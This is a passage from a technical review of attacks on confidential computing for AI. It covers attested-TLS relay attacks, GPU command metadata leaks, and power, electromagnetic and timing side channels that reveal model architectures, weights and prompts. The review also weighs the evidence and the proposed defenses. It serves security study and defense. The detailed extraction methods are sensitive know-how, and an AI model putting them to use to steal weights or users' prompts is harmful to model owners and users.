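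The commands that coordinate the work were less well protected. Gu and colleagues matched intercepted traffic against 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GPU's control processor. The headers and queue positions are in plain text, so an operator could use this metadata to follow each command's progress. An operator might also change the positions to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, so that it no longer carries out the attested software's instructions as issued.

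Memory erasure has a similar weakness. When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends a signed command to wipe it. The signature prevents an operator from changing the command, but the command is readable and the completion signal is unprotected. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information and either making transfers take constant time or adding noise to their timing.

The researchers tested a single H100 assigned to one virtual machine and reported their findings to NVIDIA. The study gives fairly good evidence that an operator cannot simply read the link, but weaker evidence that the whole path is secure, because the researchers could not inspect the closed software that carries weights and prompts. Because the confidential virtual machine holds the keys to the GPU, attacks on TDX and SEV-SNP also threaten the GPU's secrets.

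### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A data owner can also lose a secret without anyone forging an attestation report. Data owners send prompts to an enclave over an encrypted connection, usually with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which is supposed to show that the connection ends inside the enclave. But two machines that run the same approved software can produce equally acceptable reports. In a diversion attack, an attacker redirects the connection to the copy on a compromised machine, and the client doesn't notice because it has checked which software is answering but not which machine is running it. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026), attribute the problem to the protocols' ambiguous notion of identity.

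In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported another result from research led by Sardar at TU Dresden. The researchers examined seven ways of cryptographically tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine enclave's report while the client encrypted its data for a different machine. The flaw, rated high severity, affects products including Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp.

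The relay attack works because the enclave in the vulnerable designs produces its report while the two sides are still setting up the connection. The key that will encrypt the data does not exist yet, so the report cannot be tied to it. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the researchers assumed the hardware was sound and broke only a way of using it. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the distinction is correct, and Sardar also favors attestation after the setup is complete. An Internet Engineering Task Force group is now working on a standard, and Sardar (2026) notes that its charter is the organization's first to include formal analysis.

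*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another repair, TLSLatch, which requires no changes to existing applications. It attests where the server's key material for the current session came from and holds back the client's sensitive traffic until the check succeeds.

Sakurai argues that where a report is tied to the server's certificate, the relay attack succeeds only if a private key has leaked from the enclave or the attestation system, probably through a physical attack. The flaw is therefore less alarming by itself than in combination with a physical attack such as TEE.fail.

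Van Lare proposes attesting each enclave first and then giving a shared secret only to those that pass. He argues that an impostor could not attest and so would never receive the secret. This stops a machine without a valid enclave, but not an attacker who owns a machine with a genuine enclave and has fitted an interposer to it, because that machine still passes attestation.

### Tying the report to a known machine

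Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only processors in places they trust. Sakurai's TEE Anchor implements this. Every processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate for it. An organization collects the identifiers of its own machines and signs a certificate for each. A customer checks the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the report matches the one in the organization's certificate. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, this added about five milliseconds.

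The method works even against a stolen attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can still forge reports, but the reports will carry that server's identifier. The organization can also withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

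Sakurai compares the design with several others:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | AMD processors only, and apparently closed to other organizations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Built around Intel's identifiers |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud provider, through an added security module | Reading the module takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, and the module can itself be attacked |
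| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of organizations, by majority vote | Needs costly evidence of location, such as members witnessing the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that manages machines | Relies on that organization's physical security |

These schemes show only who is responsible for a server, and the customer has to infer from that whether it is free of interposers. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines through poor management or tampering before delivery. If an employee fits a DDRop board to a listed server, the server's identifier still matches.

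### Who can accept "out of scope"

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects to vendors excluding physical attacks, because physical access is the threat that enclaves are supposed to resist. The strength of this objection depends on who owns the building where the hardware runs.

Physical attacks are least concerning for customers of large clouds. An attacker there has to reach the right server, open it and also control its host software, and a provider can give those powers to different people. But De Meulemeester and colleagues still list rogue technicians, devices planted during delivery and access under legal compulsion as risks, and KU Leuven (2025) says an attacker with access to the motherboard could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace. Customers of large clouds can use a list of known machines to rule out servers in strangers' hands.

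The exclusion of physical attacks undercuts the cloud provider's sales pitch, because the provider controls physical access to the servers and runs the hypervisor. The only protection it can honestly offer against its own misconduct is a promise backed by audits and its reputation.

A model owner who installs weights on a customer's premises gets very little from the vendors' promise. The customer, who is the suspected thief, can spend weeks with the machine, and a certificate identifying the machine only confirms that it is on those premises. One successful attack is enough, because revoking the certificate does not recover copied weights. These attacks put the customer's own data in less danger, since the model owner has no physical access to the machine. To protect the weights, the model owner would need sealed equipment, tamper sensors or its own staff on site, which would make it part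 of the operator.

Blockchain networks have already faced this problem because many let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere. The WireTap researchers joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report and received its secret seed. They advised such networks to stop admitting arbitrary operators. Some networks have begun to check locations or approve individual processors, which gives up part of the openness that enclaves were supposed to make safe.

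A verifier under a treaty cannot choose an operator it trusts more, because the operator is the party under inspection. The operator may be a state, which could easily afford $159 or $1,000, and a forged attestation report would let it declare one program while running another. Checking processor identifiers would reveal work moved to an undeclared machine, but not an interposer in a declared one. Because DDRop needs only brief physical access, once, the verifier would have to inspect the memory slots before sealing the server and be able to trust the seals afterward.

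## Reading a model's architecture from the GPU's own power and temperature sensors

An attacker who wants only a model's architecture may not need to break the enclave. NVIDIA's GPUs have power and temperature sensors, and the driver lets users without administrator rights see the readings, known as telemetry. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested whether these readings reveal which transformer someone else is running on the same card.

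The assumed attacker is another customer of the same cloud company, who sends no prompts to the victim's model and has no physical access to the machine. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) lets a provider split one GPU among several customers, each with a separate share of the memory and arithmetic units. The power and temperature sensors still measure the whole physical card, so the readings each customer sees also reflect the other customers' work.

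### From a staircase to a classifier

The first experiments used a laptop GPU and a small translation model. The model's encoder reads the source sentence, and its decoder writes the translation word by word. Power rose to about 6 watts while the encoder ran, then climbed in steps to about 20 watts during decoding. With an older type of image-recognition network, power held steady at 27.5 watts.

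Translation models with more layers produced more steps, and Chaudhuri and colleagues treat the staircase as a clue to the number of layers. But their explanation of the steps is based on output words rather than layers. The decoder's input grows with each word it generates, so each word takes more computation than the last. A larger model also takes longer to translate a sentence, which gives the sensor time to record more steps. An observer could therefore rank models by size without detecting individual layers.

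The main experiments ran on an NVIDIA A40, a data-center GPU. Each model ran continuously for 120 seconds from a starting temperature of 28°C while the researchers recorded power and temperature seven times a second. They collected 100 traces per model, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The classifier was a small neural network with three convolutional layers, which detect recurring shapes in the trace, and two more layers that select an answer from a fixed list. For the pre-trained models, it first identified the family, then a separate network identified the variant within that family.

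| Models | What the classifier had to name | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine custom transformers | Attention heads | 4 | 100% |
| Custom, with 8 or 32 heads | Layers | 2 in each group | 100% |
| Custom, with 16 heads | Layers | 4 | 96.25% |
| Eight pre-trained language models | Family | 4 | 89% on average, 95% at best |
| T5 language models | Attention heads | 4 | 100% |
| Meta's language models | Layers | 2 | 100% |
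| Eight pre-trained vision models | Family | 4 | 84.75% on average, 91.25% at best |
| Vision models from Meta, Google and Microsoft | Attention heads | 3, 2 and 2 | 100% |

The averages cover five splits of the data and are fairer than the best results. Each split has 20 test traces per model, so 89% means about 712 correct answers out of 800. Four of the eight language models are from the T5 family, so a program that always answered "T5" would score 50%. For the vision models, always answering "Meta" would score 37.5%. The classifier did far better than these baselines, so the sensors clearly carry information about the model.

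The 100% scores are less impressive than they look because they apply only once the attacker knows the model's family, so mistakes in the first stage carry over. The classifier also had few options to choose from. For Meta's two language models, it only had to distinguish one with 12 layers in each half from one with 24.

### One reading every 143 milliseconds

At seven readings a second, the attacker gets one every 143 milliseconds, or 840 in a 120-second trace. A layer of the 12-layer transformer described earlier lasts well under a millisecond. Even if each layer took a full millisecond, the model would run 143 layers between two readings, or almost twelve complete passes. To detect a layer starting and stopping, the attacker would need at least two readings while it ran, so the layer would have to last more than a quarter of a second.

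The sensor blurs the signal further. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) switched more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs rapidly between high and low load and studied what the driver reported. On most cards of the A40's generation, the default reading is an average over the previous second, refreshed about every 100 milliseconds. They didn't test an A40, and Chaudhuri and colleagues don't say which driver version they used. If the A40 averages its readings the same way, neighboring readings overlap by about 86%, and the 840 numbers cover only about 120 separate seconds.

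Temperature changes more slowly still, because the chip and its heat sink take time to warm up. In the traces it climbed gradually, and faster for larger models. Chaudhuri and colleagues fed both signals to the classifier but did not report accuracy for temperature alone, so it is unclear whether temperature adds anything to the power trace. They also let the GPU cool before every run, but argue that a real attacker could skip this step because the victim's program would be running continuously. Continuous running would keep conditions steady, but the GPU would already be warm, so the traces would lack the warm-up curve that the classifier had learned.

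Readings this coarse can't resolve single layers, so the classifier must rely on overall load, such as how much power a model draws on average and how quickly it heats the card. An attacker who knows the candidate models can identify the number of heads from load alone. Meta's three vision models, for example, have widths of 192, 384 and 768, with 3, 6 and 12 heads. A classifier that can only tell these models apart by load will still get the head count right every time.

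Chaudhuri and colleagues report no comparison of models that do the same amount of work with different structures, which would be a harder test. For example, 48 layers of width 512 need about as much matrix arithmetic as 12 layers of width 1,024, because halving a layer's width quarters the arithmetic.

Their list does include the opposite case, different models with the same basic structure. T5-small and a translation model from the MarianMT family both have six encoder layers, six decoder layers, eight heads and a width of 512. T5-large and the larger of Meta's two language models match on all these figures too. A classifier that detected only these figures couldn't distinguish the models within each pair, so it could name the right family at most 75% of the time. The actual classifier averaged 89%, so it picked up other differences, perhaps in vocabulary, answer length or software. The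 trace therefore seems to identify a particular program more than it measures the program's structure.

### A list that has to contain the answer

Energon's classifier is closed-set, meaning that it picks the best match from a list fixed in advance. If a secret model had 40 layers, the classifier would still return one of the layer counts it had learned, because it has no "none of these" option. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they trained it to detect known architectures, but point out that the most downloaded transformers share a small set of layer and head counts. This is a fair argument when a company quietly serves a downloaded model, but much weaker for a proprietary design, which is the kind an owner most wants to hide. They report no test on a configuration the classifier had not seen, though they could have trained it on models with 12, 24 and 48 layers and then tested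 it on one with 32.

The models are also small, with about three billion parameters or fewer, and most are several years old. All eight language models have an encoder and a decoder, whereas most current chatbots have only a decoder. Large commercial models run across many GPUs and process requests from many users together, so the load on the GPUs varies with traffic as well as with architecture.

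A classifier trained on one card may also do worse on another. Yang and colleagues found that reported power was usually off by up to 5%, and that the size and direction of the error varied even between cards of the same type. On an A40 drawing its maximum of 300 watts, the error could be as much as 15 watts, enough for a classifier to mistake one AI model for another with a similar load. On any one card, the error is nearly proportional to the power drawn, so an attacker could correct for it by first running a known program on that card.

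### Neighbors on the same card

When a matrix multiplication ran alongside the victim, Energon's classifier still named the model family correctly 89.25% of the time on average. Accuracy within families fell to 92% for Meta's language models and 87% for T5. The abstract reports 100% for these details even with other programs running, which can at most describe the best runs. Results dropped only slightly with three or four programs at once. But a matrix multiplication is a fairly steady load, which is easier to subtract than a program whose traffic changes from minute to minute.

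Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these conditions as MIG-enabled, but the A40 does not support MIG. They also don't describe reading the sensors from a second virtual machine. The experiments therefore show that the signal persists when other work runs on the card, but they don't show that a customer confined to one partition can collect it.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested that access on an A100, which does support MIG. A program without administrator rights, running in a container with only a small slice of the GPU, could read the whole card's power draw.

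The researchers also used whole-card power to infer user data. They targeted a known language model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Stored context from a user's earlier messages affects which experts the model uses later, even when the new text is public. Using more experts takes longer, so the observer measured how long the card's power stayed high. From these times, an observer whose account had no special privileges could infer the user's age.

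The conditions favored the attacker, who could choose the public requests, repeat them many times and calibrate on other users. Each measurement took a 40-second slot, and the users were synthetic. Still, the experiment weakens the assumption that a slow sensor can reveal only something as coarse as model size. Fu and colleagues repeated the same computation to make a small difference in running time large enough for the sensor to detect.

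### What the attacker gains

Chaudhuri and colleagues tried two uses for the recovered details. In the first, they built a substitute for a MarianMT translation model with the same number of layers and heads. Its translations scored about 93.5 against the original's on BERTScore, a standard measure of text similarity. They then varied the width of the feed-forward blocks, which the side channel had not revealed, from 512 to 2,048. The score stayed between 93.08 and 93.53, so knowing the exact number of layers and heads may not matter much either. A substitute with the wrong number of layers would have tested this, but they don't report one.

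The second use was an attack on two of Google's vision models with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to make a model misclassify them. The attacker designs the changes on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target. Success rates ranged from 83% to 99%, averaging about 94%. However, adversarial images often work across different architectures, and Chaudhuri and colleagues give no results for a substitute built without the leaked details, so it is unclear how much the leak contributed.

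The leak matters most when the victim is running a public model. Once attackers identify it, they can download the weights and practise attacks on an exact copy. If the owner has fine-tuned it, they at least have the model the owner started from. For a secret model, Energon gives at best an estimate of its size and its closest match among known designs. The attacker would still have to find training data and pay to train a substitute.

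### Which readings survive in confidential mode

NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that telemetry should be disabled for sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. This was configuration advice, and NVIDIA did not say that confidential mode disables the sensors automatically. Fu and colleagues found them still enabled on at least one MIG system. That system used driver version 560, and NVIDIA had released version 580 by August 2025, so the test doesn't show whether the sensors remain enabled with newer drivers.

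Energon could not test confidential mode, which disables the performance counters, because the A40 predates it. NVIDIA also provides a developer mode that turns the counters back on, and the operator's hypervisor controls which mode the GPU uses. But NVIDIA (2025) says in the release notes for its confidential computing software that a GPU in developer mode fails attestation, so a user who checks the attestation report will notice.

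NVIDIA's documentation covers power and temperature in much less detail. The release notes list dozens of functions that don't work in confidential mode, but sensor readings are not among them. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, can display temperature, power, clock speed and performance, according to its manual. Google Cloud tells customers to run it inside a confidential virtual machine to confirm that the protection is on. Programs inside the virtual machine can therefore probably still read these sensors.

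The operator's monitoring tools on the host can't read the GPU's sensors if they depend on NVIDIA's driver. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, the host attaches the GPU to a generic pass-through driver, and NVIDIA's own driver runs inside the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues found that some of the GPU's registers remain readable from outside, but there is no public documentation on whether any of them contain sensor readings.

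The operator also has the baseboard management controller, a separate computer on the motherboard for remote maintenance. NVIDIA says these controllers normally collect temperature, power draw and fan speed independently of the host's operating system. In confidential mode they get only the card-health readings, which Nertney and Mandakolathur leave undefined. These probably include temperature, since the operator needs it to run the cooling, but may or may not include power. In an earlier white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nertney (2023) said that confidential mode closes "all sideband channels". That was too strong, since the paper also allowed the card-health readings.

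Energon assumes the attacker is another customer sharing the GPU. NVIDIA's 2023 paper listed sharing part of a GPU as a confidential use, but the 2025 version describes assigning only whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, which would exclude that attacker. The remaining potential attackers are the operator and anyone whose code runs inside the enclave. In Google's pilot, the evaluator's code shared an enclave with Gemini. Such code could query the power sensor while the model runs and hide the readings in its results, unless the list of approved functions excludes such queries.

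### Restricting the sensors

Chaudhuri and colleagues propose that GPU vendors let only administrators read power and temperature. Fu and colleagues recount a precedent. In the PLATYPUS attack, researchers recovered encryption keys from a processor's power readings without special rights, and Linux then restricted access to those readings. Restricting access takes little effort and should stop a neighbor from mounting Energon's attack. Making the sensor update less often would help much less, because the attack already works with coarse readings, and averaging preserves differences in overall load.

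The proposal would still let ordinary users see utilization and memory use, which could reveal more than power does if the figures covered the whole card. At two bytes per weight, a three-billion-parameter model takes up about 6 gigabytes, so a single memory reading would distinguish it from a much smaller one. Traffic figures for the link between processor and GPU also leak information. In Veiled Pathways, an attack cited by Fu and colleagues, a customer in one MIG partition used them to identify the language model in another. A provider would therefore need to hide all whole-card readings from customers, including power and temperature.

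Restricting sensor access to administrators doesn't stop the operator, who is the administrator and can also put a meter on the supply cables. Yang and colleagues placed a commercially available meter between the power supply and the GPU and took 5,000 readings a second. That is about 700 times as fast as Energon's sampling and would give five readings for a layer lasting one millisecond, although the circuit board smooths out some of the detail. Software permissions also don't stop an antenna from picking up the chip's radio emissions. Disabling telemetry could also remove readings that would help a verifier see what a machine is doing.

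The other proposal is to make several variants of the model that behave alike and pick one at random for each request. The owner would make them by pruning, which removes parts of a network, and distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. The defense could work even against an operator with a power meter, because it changes the computation itself. But Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test it, and an attacker who obtained traces of the variants could add them to the classifier's list. The owner would have to train, check and store every variant, and users would get answers from models that are only approximately the same. In an evaluation like Google's pilot, the evaluator would also need to test every variant, or the results would not cover every model that users receive.

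## Reading architecture and weights from electromagnetic emissions

Hiding a GPU's sensor readings doesn't stop the chip and its circuit board from emitting radio waves. An attacker can pick these up without an account on the machine and, for some purposes, without touching it.

### Why radio emissions follow the layers

Several circuits on a GPU switch at a steady rhythm, including the memory clock and the voltage regulators, and each acts as a weak, unintended transmitter. When the GPU reads or writes memory, it makes these steady signals stronger or weaker. AM radio works in the same way, by varying the strength of a constant wave to follow the sound. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, write the received signal as a product:

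s(t) = c(t) · m(t)

Here c(t) is the steady wave and m(t) is the GPU's memory activity at time t.

A GPU's memory traffic changes from layer to layer because the GPU runs the layers in order and each type moves data at its own rate. A layer reads its weights and the previous layer's output, then writes its own output. Matrix multiplications do far more arithmetic on each number they fetch than normalization steps do, so traffic jumps or drops when the GPU switches from one to the other. Xiao and colleagues found that memory traffic recorded inside a GPU rose and fell with the radio signal outside it. Encrypting the data should not change this pattern, because each layer still moves the same number of bytes.

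Manufacturers spread clock signals over a range of frequencies to reduce interference with other devices, but the emissions remain detectable several meters away. CSI NN recovered the architecture of a network on a microcontroller in 2019, and in 2022 another team did the same for networks on GPUs with a magnetic sensor placed within millimeters of the power cable. Another attack from 2022 worked from several meters away, but Xiao and colleagues class it among methods that can only recognize previously seen architectures.

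### ModelSpy

Xiao and colleagues presented their attack, ModelSpy, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In their scenario, an attacker walks past an office with a receiver in a backpack while a GPU on the other side of the wall runs a secret model. The attacker wants to learn the number of layers, the type of each layer and its settings, such as the width of a transformer layer or the number of attention heads.

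Energon's classifier, which used the GPU's own sensors, could only identify models it had been trained on. ModelSpy instead labels each moment of the signal with a layer type and then estimates each layer's settings, so it can describe an architecture that nobody has built before. With five layer types, a 100-layer network has about 10⁷⁰ possible sequences, far too many to list.

The researchers used 2,820 architectures with between 2 and 152 layers. Some were altered versions of well-known networks and others were random combinations. They ran each one ten times on each of five consumer GPUs, for a total of 141,000 inference trials. Of these, 115,000 produced only recordings of memory traffic, made with NVIDIA's profiling software on the researchers' own machines. These recordings suit the first stage of training because they are easy to collect and correctly labeled. The other 26,000 trials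 produced radio recordings, half for further training and half for testing. The 260 test architectures did not appear in the training data.

On the test recordings, made one meter from the computer, ModelSpy identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%. The first figure is the share of moments in time labeled correctly, so a program can score well by labeling the long layers correctly while missing many short ones. Xiao and colleagues adapted the 2022 magnetic method to their radio signals. It labeled 87.1% of moments correctly, but correcting its list of layers would have taken edits equal to 49% of the true list's length.

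ModelSpy's layer lists needed an average of about 14 corrections per 100 layers. The figure was about 5 for variants of AlexNet, an early image network, 9 for the transformer BERT and 20 for the much deeper ResNet-101. The lists give a good outline of an unknown model's design but are seldom exact.

The "unseen" test networks came from the same families and random generators as the training networks, so they were new arrangements of familiar parts. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that ModelSpy struggles with layer types or settings missing from its training data. A new kind of layer is therefore better protected from this attack than an unusual arrangement of standard layers.

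Accuracy also depends on where the attacker stands and what they know. The tests below used 100 unseen architectures per condition. The first four rows cover one GPU model, the RTX 3060 Ti.

| Condition | Moments labeled correctly | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| One meter, nothing in the way | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Five meters | About 87% | 81.7% |
| Wi-Fi access point one meter from the victim | 88.4% | 80.7% |
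| Trained on GPUs of a different generation, average | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| Trained with PyTorch, victim using TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

Xiao and colleagues reported a working range of six meters. At seven meters, layer accuracy fell to 42.3%. A mismatch in hardware or software reduced accuracy more than a wall did, though training on both software libraries recovered most of the loss.

A rough reconstruction can still help an attacker. Xiao and colleagues trained substitute models and used them to design adversarial images. Attacks using substitutes based on ModelSpy's reconstructions succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than attacks using a mixture of standard networks, and came within four points of the success rate with the exact architecture. Energon's developers had reported no such comparison. But much of the benefit seems to come from knowing the model's family. Against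 ResNet-101 on one set of images, attacks using the reconstruction succeeded 56% of the time, as did attacks using an ordinary ResNet-34, a much shallower network of the same family.

The evidence on language models is more limited. ModelSpy reconstructed variants of BERT, which processes text but does not generate it. For Llama and a model labeled ChatGPT, Xiao and colleagues show that the signal has visible structure but report no reconstruction. Their test networks also processed at least 64 inputs at a time, so each layer ran longer and was easier to recognize. A chatbot in the decode phase may process only one token per user in each step, and ModelSpy was weaker on short operations.

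### Recovering weights

To recover weights, an attacker has to detect the values of the data rather than the amount of data moving. As a GPU computes a layer, it multiplies inputs by weights and keeps a running sum. Overwriting the old sum with a new one takes slightly more energy when more bits change. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict the energy use over many runs for each possible value of a weight, then check which prediction best fits the measurements. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, so trying them all is easy. It is harder to detect the effect of a few bits while thousands of other calculations are running.

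In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover model weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. They placed a probe close to the chip on two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards, which are built for devices such as cameras and drones. They assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture. On the older board, collecting the recordings took ten days, and extracting each weight took another six minutes of computation.

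*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tensor cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the matrix arithmetic in modern AI. It also improved on BarraCUDA's energy prediction, which modeled only one thread, a single strand of the GPU's parallel work. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and Kraken adds up the predicted energy of all the threads in a group that use the same weight. It can also combine several moments at which that weight is in use.

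Kraken's first target was a two-layer image network on the newer Jetson board. The researchers recovered all 288 weights of the first layer and did not attack the second. They needed 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, and about 10,000 in their best example. The typical improvement over BarraCUDA is smaller than their comparison suggests. They cite the millions of recordings that BarraCUDA required, but it averaged about 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same board.

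The first layer's weights are the easiest to recover because the attacker controls its inputs. Each result that the GPU stores in this network depends on four weights. By setting three of the four inputs to zero, the researchers made the result depend on only one weight, which left 256 candidates. Deeper layers get their inputs from the previous layer. If the attacker can't force those inputs to zero, they have to guess all four weights together, and the number of candidates rises to about 4.3 billion.

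The second half of Kraken describes an exploratory attack on Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, running on an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU. The antenna stood 100 centimeters away behind glass. The researchers tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices in the first layer, those that produce the attention block's queries, keys and values. They assumed they already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 plausible values. After two million recordings, the true value ranked first for the query matrix, fifth for the key matrix and twelfth for the value matrix.

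| Experiment | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA, older Jetson board, 16-bit image network | 9,564 parameters in the first two layers | The rest of a network with millions |
| BarraCUDA, newer Jetson board, 8-bit version | 316 weights in the first layer | All later layers |
| Kraken, newer Jetson board, two-layer network | All 288 weights of the first layer | The second layer, which nobody attacked |
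| Kraken, RTX 4090 at 100 centimeters | One weight ranked first, two others narrowed to a short list | All other weights, including the seven assumed known |

Ranks this low would be very unlikely by chance, so the weights affect the signal at that distance. But an attacker who did not know the answers could not tell that the top candidate was right for one matrix and wrong for the other two. Horvath and colleagues present the three weights as examples and give no success rate for a larger sample. They call the distant attack a proof of concept that is not yet practical. If the attacker did not know the other seven weights, the search for each weight could grow from 5,106 candidates to as many as 18 trillion.

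Some facts were much easier to learn with the same antenna. Each generated token appeared as a separate burst, so an observer could count the tokens in an answer, and larger batches took visibly longer.

### Why architecture leaks more easily

A layer's type and width affect most of the GPU for as long as the layer runs, but a single weight affects a few bits in a few registers for an instant. This is why ModelSpy needed a recording of about 0.12 seconds on average to infer a model's architecture, while Kraken used two million recordings to narrow down three weights.

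At BarraCUDA's best rate of five minutes per weight, one machine would need about 1,400 years to extract the 151 million weights of the small 12-layer transformer described earlier. The work can be split among many machines, and Horvath and colleagues think a well-funded company or state could extract the full image network they attacked. But that network has millions of weights, and large language models have many thousands of times more.

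Attacks on encryption keys are a poor guide to attacks on model weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) points out that a key is short and has a fixed length, while a network may have billions of parameters that leak differently from layer to layer. An attacker who recovers most of a key can often guess the rest and test the result, but recovering 288 weights of a large model gives an attacker almost none of it.

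A fine-tuned adapter may be an exception. Many companies take a public model and train only a small addition to it, often with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original matrix W stays fixed, and the model uses

W + B·A

where B and A are two thin matrices. In the small transformer, W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, or about 1.05 million numbers. With a typical rank of 8, B and A together have only 16,384. Adapting two matrices in each of the 12 layers would create 393,216 secret numbers, about 0.3% of the model. One machine working at BarraCUDA's rate would need just under four years, and a few dozen machines could finish in weeks.

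Kraken makes this argument but does not test it. The three weights it attacked belonged to the public model, and neither study recovered an adapter. An attacker would also have to target deeper layers and could not choose inputs freely, because a language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers. Owners can also add the adapter into W before deployment, so that B and A never appear separately on the chip. Even so, an adapter trained on a company's private data is probably the most exposed set of weights, and the size of the public model underneath probably does little to protect it.

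### Prompts and answers can leak too

Size protects the data owner less than the model owner, since even one word can be sensitive. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tested this by holding a probe at the board of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, as it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They targeted the last step before each token appears, when the model compares its internal state with all 128,256 entries in its vocabulary.

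A classifier was 97.2% accurate at identifying which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model had generated. A second program reconstructed the model's internal state and used it to rank the entire vocabulary. It found the right token 94.3% of the time for words in its training data. For new words, the right token was in the top 100 67% of the time but never in the top five. Such rankings would often reveal the subject of a conversation, but not its exact words.

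Alhalawani and colleagues also reconstructed prompts from the internal state, and 88.7% of the reconstructions contained the right keyword. But every test prompt asked the model to repeat "hello" and one word from the list, so the secret word was also the word the model had just generated. Recovering that word is much easier than recovering a paragraph about a patient's symptoms. The processor also ran at a constant speed, and the researchers' software marked when the relevant step began, which a real attacker would have to work out. The model ran on an ordinary processor, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a GPU.

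### From single machines to server racks

The basic mechanism should carry over to data centers, because a server GPU also runs layers in order and moves data for each, and confidential mode does not change how much data it moves. The strength of the escaping signal is much less certain. None of these experiments used a data-center GPU, a metal server case in a full rack or confidential mode. Data-center GPUs also keep their memory in the same package as the processor, and the shorter wiring may radiate differently.

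A rack also contains many GPUs that emit similar signals at the same time. Their signals might reinforce each other if they all work on the same layer, but an antenna would pick up several overlapping sequences if each GPU holds different layers or serves different customers. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs but leave this for future work. To recover weights, the attacker may need a probe for each active part of the chip. The newer Jetson board has eight of the processing blocks that BarraCUDA targeted, while a large data-center GPU has more than a hundred.

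These obstacles are probably serious for an outsider in the corridor. They matter less if the attacker is the operator, who can open the case, switch off the neighboring servers and put the antenna wherever the signal is strongest. The operator can also run known models on the same GPU beforehand, which removes the mismatch that hurt ModelSpy most. A model owner who installs a model on a customer's premises should therefore assume that the customer can learn much of its architecture, even though no one has demonstrated this on a server.

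### Shielding, noise and changes to the computation

The four attack papers propose defenses but barely test them. Metal shielding is the simplest. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop attacks from a distance but to help much less against someone with physical access, who can remove it. Shielding also works better against radio waves than against slowly changing magnetic fields. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) used a program to deliberately send data out of a Faraday cage through a GPU's magnetic field, though they could pick it up only at very short range.

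Noise is a less attractive defense. The Wi-Fi access point in ModelSpy's tests lowered the attack's accuracy by about eight percentage points at one meter, but made little difference at two. A stronger jammer would have to cover a wide range of frequencies and could disrupt the building's own Wi-Fi. Xiao and colleagues also suggest running dummy models alongside the real one. This could hide the architecture even from an operator with a probe, but it would take GPU time away from paying users.

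Other proposals change the arithmetic. Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order, so a given weight isn't used at the same moment in every run. Masking combines secret values with random numbers, so no stored result depends on a weight alone. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues warn that such measures slow the model down. The measures also protect only the weights and, if applied to the final step, the generated words. The GPU would still run the same layers in the same order, so an attacker with an antenna could still work out the architecture.

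NVIDIA acknowledged the BarraCUDA team's findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which a model owner can't do on a customer's premises.

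## What timing reveals about models and prompts

A timing attack needs only a clock and something whose speed depends on the victim's work, not an antenna or power sensor. What attackers can learn depends largely on where they are. They might run a program on the same chip as the model, rent a different GPU in the same server, or watch encrypted packets travel between the model and its user, and the operator can do all three.

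### A neighbor on the same GPU

When NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a card among customers, each gets its own part of the L2 cache, a fast memory otherwise shared across the whole card. Older cache attacks relied on the spy and the victim pushing each other's data out of the same cache, which partitioning prevents. Gu, Levine and colleagues found a signal that still crosses the partitions (*Behind Bars*, USENIX Security 2026).

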